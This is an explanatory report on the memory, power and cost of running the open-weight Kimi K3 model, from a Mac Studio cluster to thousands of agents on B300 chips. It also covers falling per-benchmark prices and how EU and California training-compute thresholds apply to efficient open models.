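Moonshot's own files are bigger, at 1.56 terabytes, because they store most parameters in 4 bits but some in 16. A home version described in MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* takes 817 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. This much compression may make the model less accurate.

The smallest NVIDIA server that can hold Moonshot's files has eight B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Spheron, which rents out chips, charged $53.92 an hour for such a server in November 2026. It also calculated that eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short. The gap is less than 2% of the total, but because of it the user needs 16 chips instead of eight. At 3.125 bits per parameter, the model would fit on eight B200s with over 400 gigabytes to spare.

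| Machine | Memory (TB) | Price | Maximum power of chips or computers (kW) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 B300s | 2.3–4.6 | $320,000–640,000 for the chips | 9–18 | 118–370 (on 16) |
| 32 H100s | 2.6 | $64–70 an hour to rent | 22 | – |
| 4 Mac Studios | 2.0 | $64,000 | 1.1 | 14.7 |

The B300 prices are based on Epoch AI's assumption of $40,000 per chip and exclude the rest of the server. The speeds are vLLM's results for GB300s, the rack version of the chip. The higher speed uses speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran the model on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, and Spheron charges about $70 for the same number. The power figure for the Macs uses Apple's maximum rating of 270 watts each.

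A laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory can also run Kimi K3 by reading the experts from disk as the model needs them. A developer who did this reported on Hugging Face that each token requires reading about 17 gigabytes. The laptop produced about one token every three seconds, so a 500-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

For most people the obstacle is the price of enough fast memory. If the four Macs ran day and night for five years, they would produce about 2.3 billion tokens, at a hardware cost of about $28 per million. Electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour would add less than $4 per million. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million new input tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. Even if the Macs used no electricity, their output would cost nearly twice as much as Moonshot's. If the owner used them for only an hour a day, the hardware alone would cost about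 $660 per million tokens.

Power is a greater obstacle for someone who wants data-centre speeds at home. A standard American household circuit supplies about 1.8 kilowatts, which is enough for the four Macs but only about a fifth of what the eight chips in a B300 server can draw.

The Macs' speed depends heavily on the links between them. Each token requires reading about 30 gigabytes of compressed parameters. At Apple's rated memory speed of 819 gigabytes a second each, four Macs could together read those parameters more than 100 times a second, but they produce only 14.7 tokens a second. They probably spend much of the remaining time communicating with each other. In tests on a similar cluster with the older Kimi K2, a faster way of exchanging data raised the speed from 5 tokens a second to 25, according to Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*.

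Agents are harder to run locally because their inputs are so long. The Mac cluster processes input at 238 tokens a second. The median request in SemiAnalysis's test of coding agents was 88,000 tokens, which would take the cluster about six minutes to process if it had none of them stored from earlier steps. MindStudio reports that the cluster took four hours to build a web application that a cloud service, using other models, built in 15 minutes.

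### One copy or thousands of agents

Once a user has enough memory for one copy of a model, running more agents mainly takes more chips and power. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that each B300 processes 6,083 tokens a second on agent work when each user gets 50 tokens a second. That figure seems to include input tokens.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each process an average of 1,000 tokens a second, equal to one 88,000-token request every minute and a half:

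10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 6,083 ≈ 1,640 chips

The chips would cost about $66 million and draw 1.8 megawatts. The whole data centre would need about 4.4 megawatts at Epoch AI's ratio, and its electricity would cost about $3.7 million a year at the industrial price. Renting the chips at Spheron's price would cost about $11,000 an hour.

The number of chips needed could vary widely with the type of work. Lambda, a cloud company, got only about 93 tokens a second from each of 16 B200s in a test where a fifth of the tokens were output. Producing output takes far more work than handling input that the system has already stored.

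Chips that did twice as much work per joule would let a company running 10,000 agents run 20,000 on the same power, but they would not help a hobbyist whose computer has too little memory for one copy of the model. More efficient chips could therefore widen the gap in how much work the two can do, even though both have the same model.

### Falling prices for people who rent access

People who rent access don't have to buy memory, and the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of running benchmarks on current and past models. For frontier models, the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

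The cost of running a whole benchmark is a better measure than the price per token, because newer models often write much longer answers. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. If a model's price per token is a fifth as high but it uses five times as many tokens, the total cost is the same. Epoch AI also found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but at very different rates for different tasks.

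*The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. A rough calculation suggests that hardware was responsible for only a small part. Computation per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so its share of a five- to tenfold fall is:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 17%, to ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 25%

Lower electricity bills account for even less, since electricity is only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

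These estimates end in 2025, and the fall in prices may have slowed since. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. The most capable models have not become cheap, and *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the improvement in benchmark scores came from using more expensive models.

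### Laws that count training operations

Some laws require extra oversight of models trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

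As computation gets cheaper, more developers will cross these thresholds, and the EU's will cover many who are far from the frontier. By the earlier estimate for Rubin chips, a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $1.4 million, and a one-megawatt site can complete it in about six weeks.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Epoch AI's data show how far this has already gone:

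| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as Grok 4 using just over 1% as many operations, and stayed below both thresholds. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Distillation may explain part of such gaps.

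Kimi K3 is probably above the EU's training-compute threshold and below California's. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, at six operations per token for each of the 104 billion parameters in use, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take about 160 trillion tokens.

Neither law relies entirely on a fixed number. The European Commission can change its threshold, and can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. Regulators could keep up with better algorithms this way, but a threshold low enough to cover today's efficient models would also cover many older and weaker ones.

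The thresholds also apply to training, so they don't limit how many copies of a finished model someone runs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A law can require a developer to test for such abilities before releasing a model, but once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use.
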